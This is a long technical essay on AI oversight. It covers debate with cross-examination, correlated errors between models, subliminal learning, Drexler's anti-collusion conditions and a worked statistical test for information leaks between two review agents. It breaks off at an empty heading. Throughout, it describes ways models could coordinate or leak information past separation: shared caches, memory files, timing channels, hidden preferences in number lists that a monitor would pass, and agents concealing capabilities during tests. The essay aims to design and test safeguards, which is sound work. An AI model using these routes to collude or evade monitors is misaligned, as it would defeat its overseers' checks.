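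One physics debate was about a floating iceberg with a large air bubble inside. A debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't imply that the water spills over. If it includes the air, its displacement doesn't increase. No single meaning supports both steps, but the debater could defend each step separately by changing the meaning.

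To prevent this, Barnes and colleagues introduced cross-examination. The opponent can question a copy of the debater from just after it made the claim, and might ask whether "the iceberg" includes the air. The copy does not know which step the opponent will attack, so it cannot pick the meaning that suits that step. If every copy gives the same meaning, the opponent attacks the step that fails under it. If copies give different meanings, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction.

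In theory, cross-examination extends debate from problems in PSPACE to those in NEXP, the same gain that a second prover brings. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) defines it as questioning "independent, non-communicating copies" of both debaters. One debater can then write out an entire computation, the other can point to a supposed mistake, and the judge needs to check only that place. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes cross-examination as erasing the opponent's memory of the current debate before asking whether a claim is true.

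The copy should receive everything the debater had seen when it made the claim, because otherwise it may not know what the claim meant. It must not see anything that happened afterwards.

| What to withhold | What a dishonest copy could do with it |
|---|---|
| The debate after the claim | Choose the meaning that best supports the later argument |
| Which step the opponent will attack | Choose the meaning that makes this step true |
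| Other copies' questions and answers | Avoid contradicting the other copies |

The iceberg argument has two disputed steps, so the copy needs only one leaked bit to know which one to defend. The opponent can leak this bit by wording the question carelessly. For example, a question that mentions the water spilling over suggests which step the opponent has in mind.

Erasing the debate from a copy's context doesn't help if the same information is available elsewhere. A debater with a long-term memory file may record the opponent's challenge there, and the copy will read the file when it starts. A shared package store can also hold a record of the challenge. If the copy shares a prompt cache with the main debate and can time replies, it can test guesses about the challenge's wording. In each case, the copy can adapt its answer to the later debate, so the opponent can no longer treat the answer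 as a commitment.

The simplest precaution is to give each copy only the saved text and the question, with no tools, memory file or network access. A tester can confirm this with the same kind of replay check used for CaMeL, changing only the later debate.

Barnes and colleagues also suggested a way to approximate cross-examination with human debaters, who cannot be copied. Each debater has a partner who leaves the room. If a debater seems to have changed what they meant by an earlier claim, the debater and their partner answer the same question, but the partner has read the debate only up to that claim. The challenger's partner then sees both answers and tries to guess which came from the person who had read less. If these guesses were right clearly more than half the time over many debates, the later discussion must have influenced the answers. But Barnes and colleagues had not tried the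 method, and under their rules a single correct guess would decide the debate, even though a random guess is right half the time.

Copies of one model may also give the same false answer without communicating. Cross-examination still works in that case, because a consistent answer commits the debater to one version of the argument. Barnes and colleagues worried more that training might be unstable, because a debater would have an incentive to coordinate with its own copies while remaining unpredictable to its opponent, which is another copy of the same model.

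### Work on debate in 2025 and 2026

Some recent papers use "cross-examination" for a procedure that does not need separate copies. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies how few bits of a debate a judge has to read. In its procedure, one debater carries out a computation, the other points to an alleged error, and the judge checks only that step. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses a similar procedure in which one debater estimates probabilities and the other can dispute any estimate. Both debaters can follow the whole exchange, so a shared cache would not undermine these protocols the way it undermines questions to an isolated copy.

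Debate would still have other problems even if the copies were perfectly separated. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that it requires two equally capable models, one of which tells the truth. They instead designed proofs with a single untrusted prover, for computations that tolerate some wrong answers or use an oracle with a simple mathematical structure. Guan and colleagues' rewinding protocol builds on this work and requires much less effort from the verifier.

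*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on oversight should focus on learning. Even if a debate can certify the answer to any problem in PSPACE, a judge may not be able to use debates to train a model to solve such problems. Experimental results are mixed. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper cites a study in which debate did not significantly improve on asking a weak judge model directly, unless the debaters had information the judge lacked.

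Evaluators who can save and restore a model's complete state have a good reason to prefer rewinding to debate, because rewinding does not require either model to be honest. They still have to make sure that the model cannot store anything outside the saved state, which is easier for a model that only answers questions than for an agent with tools and network access.

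## Models that agree without exchanging information

Cross-examination works even if all of a debater's copies give the same false answer. Most other cross-checks fail in that case, because they treat agreement between two models as a sign that the answer is right. Agreement may come from a leak or from shared training, so it is weak evidence of a leak. Proof that two models cannot exchange information is also weak evidence that their errors are independent.

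### How often separate models agree

Suppose two models answer questions with four options each, and each model is right 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options, they agree with probability

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 ≈ 0.653

Suppose two models answer four-option questions independently, each is right 80 percent of the time, and each is equally likely to choose any of the wrong options when it errs. They are both right on 64 percent of questions and choose the same wrong option on 1.3 percent, so they agree on about 65 percent. An evaluator who sees 75 percent agreement over 1,000 questions can rule out chance, because the standard error is only 1.5 percentage points. But at least three explanations fit that result, and in all of them each model is still right 80 percent of the time.

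| Explanation | What would produce 75 percent agreement | Same wrong option when both are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A leak | B copies A's answer on 28 percent of questions | 77 percent |
| Misleading questions | 6 percent of questions lead both models to the same wrong option | 83 percent |
| Shared training | Both learned the answers to the same 64 percent of questions, and each is right on 44 percent of the rest | 33 percent |

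The last column would rule out this simple version of shared training, but it hardly distinguishes a leak from misleading questions. The models would both be wrong on only about 80 of the 1,000 questions, so the difference between 77 and 83 percent could easily be chance. Shared training can also give models the same misconceptions, which would have the same effect on the results as misleading questions.

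Agreement of 65 percent would not rule out a leak either, because B might read A's answers and ignore them, or copy some and deliberately differ from others.

### Separately written programs that failed together

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption with 27 programs written by students at two American universities.

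Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students all worked from one written specification and received 15 examples. The researchers told them not to discuss the project and answered questions by email, so that nobody would get an accidental hint in conversation. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared 241 output values per input with those of a trusted reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126 inputs. The observed number was about 100 standard deviations higher, so Knight and Leveson rejected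 independence.

The result is unlikely to come from students breaking the rule against talking, because a preliminary analysis found every common fault in programs from both universities. Four programs, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different results when a computer rounds numbers. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make the same mistakes there.

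The experiment covered one fairly small program, and Knight and Leveson did not conclude that N-version programming never works. Supporters of the method criticized the study anyway, and the two researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They used the original specification and 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. At least two of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

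Many of the agents made the same geometric mistake. Under the specification, each program had to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The faulty programs checked the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the language or the agent software often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

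Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average single program would have failed about 173 times. Voting can remove a mistake only when most of the group does not share it.

### Shared errors in language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. It uses published answers from two public leaderboards: Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, and one run by Hugging Face, with 349 models and 12,032 questions.

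| Leaderboard | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60 percent | 33 percent |
| Hugging Face | 42 percent | 13 percent |

Models agreed more on their errors when they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. On Helm, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.87 percent of the time when both were wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two. Agreement this high is a good reason to ask how the models were made, but it isn't enough to determine that.

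This measure leaves out how often two models are wrong on the same question. In the example of two models with 80 percent accuracy, raising the share of identical wrong answers from 33 to 60 percent would raise agreement only from 65.3 to 66.4 percent. To reach 75 percent, the models would also have to be right or wrong on the same questions more often than they would by chance.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure that covers both effects, called CAPA. In its basic form it is

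CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is what independent models of the same accuracy would show. Zero means no more agreement than chance, and 1 is the maximum. The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option, not just its final choice. For the example, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. This equals the share of answers that B would have to copy from A, yet misleading questions that produce 75 percent agreement give the same value. CAPA measures how similar two models' answers are, whatever the cause.

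Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 models to difficult questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own on a separate multiple-choice test, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Part of the correlation arose because more accurate models were also more similar to the judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71 percent correct and a larger Llama model 67 percent, although the small model had scored 41 percent on the multiple-choice test and the larger one 51 percent. Choosing a judge that has never seen the other model's work would not prevent this bias.

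Goel and colleagues also found that, among 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes. Wrong answer keys could produce some of this pattern, since two capable models would both give the correct answer and be marked wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this problem in numerical estimation questions. Removing the 5.5 percent of questions with suspect answers reduced the models' shared error by only about 5 percent.

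That paper also shows that models can share errors even when their answers are sampled independently. The researchers asked 15 small models the same questions many times. For any one model, the deviations of two answers from its average answer to that question were almost uncorrelated (−0.010 to +0.032), as one would expect from separate runs. But the average errors of two different models had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods less sensitive to extreme values. The models were wrong about the same questions in the same direction, and asking any of them more often would not have corrected that.

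Other recent studies find shared errors in different tasks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions. *Hidden Clones* (2026) estimates that 17 models that interpret images are statistically equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent.

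Comparing models in pairs can also understate how often every model in a panel fails on the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2 percent, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 percent. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent, but even 3 percent is above the prediction.

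Choosing models for their differences helps somewhat. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared panels selected for diversity with equally capable panels. On all ten benchmarks, the diverse panels gave fewer wrong answers, with reductions of 0.2 to 4.3 per 100 questions.

### Subliminal learning

Models can also become alike because one trains on another's output, even if the output seems to have nothing to do with what they come to share. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues named this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

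    1. Tell a teacher model that it loves cats.
    2. Have it continue thousands of lists of random numbers.
    3. Discard every reply that contains anything except numbers.
    4. Train a student model on the rest, without the instruction about cats.
    5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), student models trained on 25,800 number lists answered "cat" between 3 and 87 percent of the time, depending on the training method. The rate was 3 percent when training adjusted all the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It rose to 87 percent with LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to the weights, at its smallest setting.

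Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on teacher and student starting from the same weights. A simplified version of their argument shows why. Let the teacher's weights differ from the common starting point by a small change d, such as the one that makes it love cats. For any given input, let the matrix J describe how the model's output responds to small changes in its weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jd. If training reduces the squared difference with a small step of size η, the student's weights change by about

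ηJᵀJd

The overlap between this change and d is η‖Jd‖², which cannot be negative. Imitating the teacher on any input, including number lists, therefore moves the student towards the teacher's weights or leaves it where it is. This is not guaranteed if the student started from unrelated weights.

Experiments mostly suggest that a shared starting model is important for transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between two unrelated models, Qwen and OLMo. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained to count letters passed on some of this skill through its answers to unrelated instructions. A student with a different base model gained nothing, scoring 9.5 percent against 9.3 percent for a control student.

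But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found weak transfer between different models. They trained many students of a small model called Pythia on number lists and compared them with controls trained on lists from an unbiased teacher. The table shows how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than every control did, and by how much the typical one of these students exceeded its own control.

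| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median increase among these |
|---|---|---|
| The same trained model | 97 percent | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights only | 47 percent | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data only | 16 percent | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19 percent | 0.8 points |

A shared starting model thus makes the effect much stronger but is not necessary. Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared at both high and low LoRA settings and called it a fragile artifact of the method. Feng and colleagues tuned the training speed separately for each setting and found strong transfer at low settings. Tang and colleagues observed transfer without LoRA.

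A monitor that looks for suspicious content would pass these number lists, because they contain no words. Ordinary text can also carry a preference. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher model that preferred dolphins paraphrased other texts, and a filter kept only the faithful paraphrases. Student models trained on these paraphrases chose dolphins about 19 percentage points more often. The increase was 18 points even when the original texts contradicted the preference.

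The preference leaves a statistical trace in the data. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that occurred equally often, between 40 and 92 percent of the effect remained in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 percent remained in OLMo. A check of number frequencies would therefore miss much of what some models pass on. A more reliable test changes the teacher's preference, keeps its prompts the same, trains a student on each set of outputs and compares the students. This is the same test as for any other leak, with the teacher's preference as the secret input.

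The tester also has to question the student models under the right conditions. In Nief and colleagues' study, wolves appeared in 50 percent of one student model's answers when the prompt began with the standing instructions used in training, but in only 13 percent without them.

All these experiments changed the student's weights, so they do not show that an agent picks up a preference by reading another agent's numbers during a task. If the training happened before the period a separation test covers, it is a common cause of any later agreement. If an agent is still being trained on another's outputs during that period, those outputs are a channel, and inspecting their content is not enough to show that the channel is harmless.

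### Drexler's conditions against collusion

Shared mistakes are accidental, but some AI safety researchers worry that capable models would deliberately support each other's deceptions, which would defeat any plan to have one AI system check another. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler argues that designers can easily prevent such collusion by choosing the conditions under which the systems work.

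| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| Deceptions that survive a defector | Deceptions that any one system can expose |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposing goals |
| Repeated decisions that everyone can see | Single decisions that are mostly hidden |
| Common knowledge of the situation | Little shared knowledge of the situation |

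Drexler would have several different systems propose answers and others look for faults in them. Each system would get only the information it needs for its task and keep no memory of earlier tasks. Many of these choices would make sense anyway, since competing proposals and varied critics tend to improve answers. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler's 2025 version of the argument, adds limits on which systems can communicate.

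The most serious objection is that similar systems can cooperate without communicating. Each can work out that they would all do better by cooperating, predict that the others will reach the same conclusion, and act on it. Copies of one model are especially well suited to this, because each can predict the others by considering what it would do itself. Like the players in the CHSH game, they can follow a common strategy after the tester separates them, and they may not need to agree on it beforehand.

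Drexler's report anticipates a version of this objection. It grants, for the sake of argument, that nearly isolated superintelligent systems would infer that others like themselves exist and would be inclined to collude with them. But it argues that systems that capable would also infer that they face different systems, including judges and competitors with opposing roles, and would therefore recognise that joint deception is risky or impossible.

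This is a good reply if the systems are different. It does not help an evaluator who runs a thousand copies of one model, and Drexler lists similarity among the conditions that make collusion easier. The research on correlated errors also suggests that models from different companies may be less diverse than they appear. If all the critics share a blind spot, adding more of them will not expose the deceptions that fall within it, and those deceptions would succeed without any collusion. Nobody has tested Drexler's argument on superintelligent systems, so for now it supports building varied checks but does not guarantee that they will work.

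### Testing for leaks and measuring shared errors

Models that coordinate without exchanging messages cannot convey new information to each other. Two copies of a model may both decide to approve a certain kind of code, but if one receives a fresh random number, the other cannot infer it from their shared training. Evaluators should therefore test for leaks with values that a model could not predict from its training.

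An ordinary program should generate the test values at the start of each run, because two copies of a model asked to invent a random word may choose the same one. With 128 random bits, the chance that agent B produces agent A's value by luck is about one in 3 × 10³⁸. A verdict of "approve" or "reject" is a poor test value because two reviewers will often agree without any leak.

The evaluator should measure correlated error separately, using questions with known answers and runs that have already passed the leak test. The evaluator counts how often both models are wrong and how often they give the same wrong answer. For a panel of more than two models, the evaluator should also count directly how often all of them are wrong on the same question.

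Two models with 80 percent accuracy and independent errors would both be wrong on 4 percent of questions. If the true figure is 8 percent, the evaluator needs about 200 questions for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. A second model that corrected every error it did not share would then reduce errors from 20 percent to 8 percent instead of 4 percent, and stricter separation between the models would not lower the 8 percent.

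## A worked test for leakage between two review agents

Suppose a company has two agents, A and B, review every code change. Both run the same model, and the company wants to know whether any information from A's review reaches B. The test gives A a random value and checks whether B also has it. The company and its services are imaginary, but the probabilities in this example would hold for any real system that met the same conditions.

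### The specification

| Item | In this example |
|---|---|
| Components | Agents A and B, in separate containers on one server |
| A's secret | One of 16 review topics, such as memory handling or access checks, that A must examine first, and a random string of 128 bits that A must put in its notes |
| What B may observe | Its own prompt, files and tool results, including error messages and reply times |
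| Allowed common inputs | The code change, the general review instructions, the list of 16 topics and the date |
| Assumed effort | Both agents do ordinary reviews, and B does not try to find out A's topic |
| Period covered | From the start of A's review until B has answered a question about A's topic |
| Tolerated leak rate | B learns A's topic in fewer than 5 percent of reviews |

The tolerated rate is much higher than the 0.01 bits per review in the earlier specification for two code reviewers. Identifying one of 16 topics takes 4 bits, so an average of 0.01 bits corresponds to revealing the whole topic in one review out of 400. The tester would need about 108,000 trials to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a leak that rare. Running them one after another at ten minutes each would take about two years. A company that needs the stricter limit has to remove shared services or rely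 on a proof, because testing alone would take too long.

### The inventory of shared services

The tester then lists everything through which A could affect what B observes. Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983) describes a systematic way to do this. The analyst makes a table with a row for each property of each shared resource and a column for each operation, and marks which operations read or change which properties. Each property needs its own row because one program may be able to read a file's contents while another can tell only whether the file is locked. The simplified version below lists agents instead of operations.

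| Shared service | Who can read it | Who can write to it | When it is cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code repository | A and B | The tester | Before each trial |
| Package store: files | A and B | A nightly update program | Never |
| Package store: download record | The update program | A and B, by downloading | Monthly |
| Package store: fast cache | A and B, from reply times | A and B, by downloading | Nightly |
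| Web proxy's cache | A and B, from pages and reply times | A and B, by opening pages | After a day |
| Address lookup (DNS) | A and B, from reply times | A and B, by looking up addresses | After an hour |
| Model server's prompt cache | A and B, from reply times and token counts | A and B, by sending prompts | After an hour |
| Long-term memory | Each agent, its own part | Each agent, its own part | Never |
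| Log collector | The tester | A and B | After 90 days |
| Job queue | A and B, from waiting times | A and B, by running longer | When jobs end |
| Processor and memory hardware | A and B, from their own speed | A and B, by using it | Not between turns |

For a storage channel, Kemmerer requires that the sender can change a property and the receiver can detect the change. Neither agent can write to the code repository, so it fails the first condition and the tester can ignore it.

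The download record can leak information even though B cannot read it. Suppose the update program deletes packages that nobody has downloaded that month. It reads the download record and changes the list of files, which B can read. If a rarely used package is still listed, B can infer that somebody installed it. Kemmerer's method finds such indirect routes by adding an entry wherever one operation reads a property in order to change another, and repeating this until no new entries appear. Kemmerer said that the method raises confidence but does not guarantee that an analyst finds every channel. The method also assumes that only one program is active at a time, which is not true of agents on a modern server.

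A tester can find missing rows by checking published lists of channels. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) list seven in *AgentLeak*: final answers, messages between agents, tool inputs, tool results, shared memory, logs, and files that agents produce. They tested five models on tasks with private data. When several agents worked together, private data leaked through final answers, messages or shared memory in 68.9 percent of runs, but it appeared in the final answer in only 27.2 percent. A tester who read only B's verdicts would miss leaks that appear only in messages or shared memory. The list omits reply times and hardware, so the tester has to add those.

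*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) uses the same seven channels and points out that only messages and memory reads identify a recipient. For a log or a file, the record shows only who wrote it, so the tester has to work out from the system's permissions who could have read it.

Some sharing is deliberate, such as a style guide that both reviewers consult. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* recommends naming each shared area and explicitly granting each agent access to it, instead of sharing by default. If nobody can explain why both agents need a service in the table, the company should separate it before testing.

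### Four hundred guesses

The tester runs 400 trials, each with a different code change:

    1. A program draws one of the 16 topics and a new random string for A.
    2. A and B review the same code change.
    3. B submits its verdict. The harness removes B's tools
       and asks B to name A's topic.
    4. The program compares B's answer with the topic
       and searches B's log for the string.

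If B knows nothing about the topic, it is right one time in 16 however it chooses its answer, so the tester should expect about 25 correct answers, or hits. The probability of getting 37 or more by chance is about 1.2 percent, so the tester decides in advance to report a leak if there are at least 37 hits. The tester counts a trial as a miss if B gives no answer.

Now suppose B learns the topic in a share λ of the reviews and guesses in the rest. Its chance of a hit is

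λ + (1 − λ)/16

| Share of reviews in which B learns the topic | Expected hits | Chance of 37 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 1.2 percent |
| 1 percent | 29 | 7 percent |
| 2 percent | 33 | 23 percent |
| 3 percent | 36 | 47 percent |
| 5 percent | 44 | 88 percent |
| 10 percent | 63 | More than 99.9 percent |

The test is good at detecting a leak that affects 5 percent of reviews but poor at detecting one that affects 1 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the smaller leak, the tester would need about 7,000 trials, which would take seven weeks instead of three days.

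How much leakage a pass rules out also depends on the score. With 25 hits, the tester can be 95 percent confident that B learns the topic in at most about 2.5 percent of reviews. With 36 hits, the system still passes, but the true rate could be nearly 6 percent, which is above the tolerated rate. The tester should therefore report this upper limit with the result.

The small number of topics makes the test sensitive to partial leaks. Suppose B can infer from reply times only whether A's topic is in the first or second half of the list. B's chance of a hit doubles to one in eight, and the test detects the leak about 98 percent of the time. If B had to guess a 128-bit string instead, the same hint would still double its chance, but that chance would remain practically zero and the test would almost certainly miss the leak.

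Detection also depends on how a leak is spread over the reviews. If every review gives B a hint worth 0.01 bits, B's hit rate can rise from 6.25 to about 9.3 percent, and the test has a slightly better than even chance of detecting the leak. If the leak instead reveals the whole topic once in 400 reviews, the average is the same, but the chance of detection is about 2 percent.

To test for leaks from B to A, the tester has to repeat the trials with the roles exchanged.

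### Searching for a random string

The second measurement uses the random string as a canary. A single appearance in B's log reveals a leak.

LatticeFlow's *Session Isolation (Claude Managed Agent)* is a published test of this kind for two sessions of one agent. Its memory check gives the first session a secret and asks the second session for it, and a judge model looks for any sign that the second session knows the secret, including paraphrases. In its file check, the agent writes a unique string to a file in the first session. The test confirms that the write succeeded, asks the agent to retrieve the file in the second session, and searches every tool result for the string.

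Each check uses one pair of sessions. This is enough to find a constant fault, such as a disk that every session shares, but an occasional leak will usually escape it. How much a clean result rules out depends on the number of runs. If a leak has probability π in each of n independent runs, the probability of seeing none is (1 − π)ⁿ. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on small medical trials, sets this equal to α, the accepted risk of error, and solves for the upper limit:

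π = 1 − α^(1/n)

With α = 0.05, one clean pair is compatible with a leak rate of up to 95 percent, and 400 clean runs are compatible with a rate of up to 0.75 percent. The rule of three approximates the limit for many runs by dividing 3 by the number of runs, which also gives 0.75 percent for 400.

This limit is much lower than the guessing test can provide, but it applies only to leaks that copy the string into something the log records. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends that when a count is zero, researchers ask how many patients took part, for how long, and how thorough the search was. A search for canaries can miss most leaks. When El Yagoubi and colleagues compared methods on 1,000 labelled passages, searching for planted markers found 8 percent of the leaks. Most of the others were paraphrases or facts that carried no marker. If canaries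 caught the same share of leaks between the two reviewers, no hits in 400 runs would limit the total leak rate only to about 9 percent.

Ogundoyin and Ikram found that agents in eight frameworks reproduced checkable values, such as phone and account numbers, exactly in only 48 percent of cases. Searching for fragments of the string as well as the whole string would catch some faulty copies. But a reply could also help B guess the topic just by arriving sooner, and this search would not detect that.

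### Why the topic has to be random

The calculation for the guessing test needs no assumptions about how B chooses its answers. B may have the same training as A, prefer certain topics, or correctly predict which topic a human manager would choose for that code change. None of this helps B guess, because the program's choice doesn't depend on any of it. If B always answers "access checks", for example, it will still be right one time in 16 on average.

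The tester must draw the topic for each trial at random, independently of the others. If each of the 16 topics were instead used exactly 25 times, B could work out which remained if it found the topics of earlier trials. With independent draws, knowing earlier topics doesn't help B guess the current one. B must also have no access to the program that makes the draw or to its random seed.

Without random assignment, an apparent leak may have another explanation. Ogundoyin and Ikram ran 244 pairs of trials that differed only in one private value. They then used features of the agents' behaviour that did not reveal the value to try to tell the two trials in each pair apart. After five turns, a statistical classifier was right 56.6 percent of the time, clearly more than the 50 percent expected by chance. But the two trials had always run in the same order, so the order could have caused the difference.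 They concluded that the result did not establish a leak, and that settling the question would require a random order or repeated runs.

Many auditors have only passive logs, records of ordinary work in which nobody assigned a secret at random. They have to check whether B's observations are related to A's notes in ways that the allowed common inputs and other shared conditions don't explain. For example, two busy agents might both slow down because the server is overloaded. Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that no general test can distinguish a leak from such effects when the shared conditions include a continuous quantity such as server load. If a test raises a false alarm at most 1 percent of the time in every situation where A and B are separate, it also detects any given leak at most 1 percent of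 the time, however many runs the auditor has. This is because no two runs have exactly the same load, so a sufficiently complicated effect of load could always explain the pattern.

The theorem does not apply if the shared conditions take only a few values, because the auditor can then run the test separately for each value. Shah and Peters also note that the problem becomes solvable when the distribution of one variable given the shared conditions is known. Random assignment provides that distribution, since every topic has probability 1/16 whatever the server load.

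One proposed test for passive logs is to predict A's and B's measurements separately from the shared conditions, then check whether the prediction errors are correlated. This controls false alarms if the predictions are accurate enough. An auditor would have to justify a model of how server load, time of day and the code change affect both agents, and the conclusion could be no more reliable than that model.

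Measuring the size of a leak from logs is also difficult. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider methods that work for any kind of data and guarantee, with 99 percent confidence, that two variables share at least a certain amount of information. From N samples, such a method will almost never report more than

2 ln N + 5

in natural units, each worth about 1.44 bits. For 400 logged reviews, the maximum is about 24.5 bits per review, even if B copied thousands of bits of A's notes every time. If all 400 notes are different, the auditor cannot tell whether A chooses from about 24 million possible notes or from vastly more.

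That result concerns proving that a leak is large. An auditor who wants to show that the average leak is small has a different problem, because a sample of reviews can miss rare but large leaks. Suppose B obtains 8,000 bits of A's notes, about 1,000 characters, in one review out of 10,000. The average is 0.8 bits per review, 80 times the limit in the earlier specification, but a sample of 400 reviews has a 96 percent chance of including no such case. The guessing test avoids both problems by using a secret of exactly 4 bits. However, it measures only what B learns about the topic, not what else B might learn from the notes.

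### Positive controls

A score near 25 might mean that nothing leaked, or that B received the topic but did not use it. To tell which, the tester runs 40 more trials with a deliberate leak, as in the audits of prompt caches. In these, the tester puts A's topic in a file that B normally opens during a review.

Suppose B names the topic correctly in 25 of the 40. Allowing for lucky guesses, B used the planted information about 60 percent of the time. A real leak that reached B in 5 percent of reviews would then affect its answer in only 3 percent, and the chance of detecting the leak would fall from 88 percent to about 47 percent. To improve detection, the tester can run more trials or word the final question so that B is more likely to recall what it has seen.

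A planted file shows that B can use a note in that file, but not that B would notice a difference in reply times. The tester therefore needs either a control for each kind of channel in the inventory or a statement of which kinds the test could not have detected. The controls should use separate copies of the shared services, because a planted topic left in the real package store could turn up in a later trial.

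Another check is whether A reached a step where a leak was possible, because an agent that often fails early would otherwise look safe. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, reports a joint study by the Singapore and Korean AI safety institutes. If an agent failed before it could have leaked something, the researchers marked the corresponding safety criterion as "not applicable" and counted these cases separately.

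If A writes the string in its notes in only 300 of the 400 trials, the other 100 don't test whether notes leak, and the rule of three gives a limit of 1 percent instead of 0.75 percent. The guessing test still has to include all 400 trials. If A times out more often on some topics, dropping the 100 trials would make the other topics more common among those left, and B could score above one in 16 by always naming one of them. Dropping abandoned rounds causes the same problem in the CHSH game.

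### Delayed trials and deliberate communication

In the trials so far, B answers shortly after A's review, and neither agent is trying to find or send anything. The tester can relax these conditions one at a time, and each change broadens the conclusion that a pass supports.

| Trials | What a pass supports |
|---|---|
| Both agents review normally at the same time | B seldom learns A's topic by accident during a review |
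| B starts an hour, a day or a week after A has finished | A's review seldom leaves traces that B comes across after that delay |
| The tester asks B at the start to find A's topic | B seldom finds traces of A's review even when it looks for them |
| The tester asks A to send the topic and B to receive it | These agents seldom manage to communicate in the time allowed |

Starting B after a delay can reveal messages in stores that outlast a container. The tester can use the inventory to choose the delays. The package store's fast cache empties overnight, for example, so the tester might start some copies of B an hour later and others the next day. If only the first group does well, the fast cache is a likely route, although the web proxy's cache also empties within a day. The package files and long-term memory never clear, so no delay is long enough to rule them out. Because every trial uses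 a different code change, B can match an old note to the right review.

Each delay needs enough trials of its own. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups. If the tester divides 400 runs equally among four delays and finds no string, the limit for each delay is 3 percent, rather than the 0.75 percent that 400 runs at a single delay would give.

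For the last row of the table, the tester lets the agents agree on a plan before separating them and drawing the topic, as in the CHSH test. This makes the test much harder for the system to pass. In OpenAI's test of separate virtual machines, agents communicated through shared hardware when asked to, although two agents doing ordinary reviews on the same machines might never have done so. A company may reasonably accept a channel that agents use only on request if it worries only about accidents, but it should not if it worries about collusion.

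Agents may pass these trials because they refused the request, ran out of time or concealed what they can do. Trials with an open channel would reveal a refusal or a lack of time, but not always concealment. A later model may also find a route that the current one missed, so a pass does not carry over to the next model.

### How the test itself can fail

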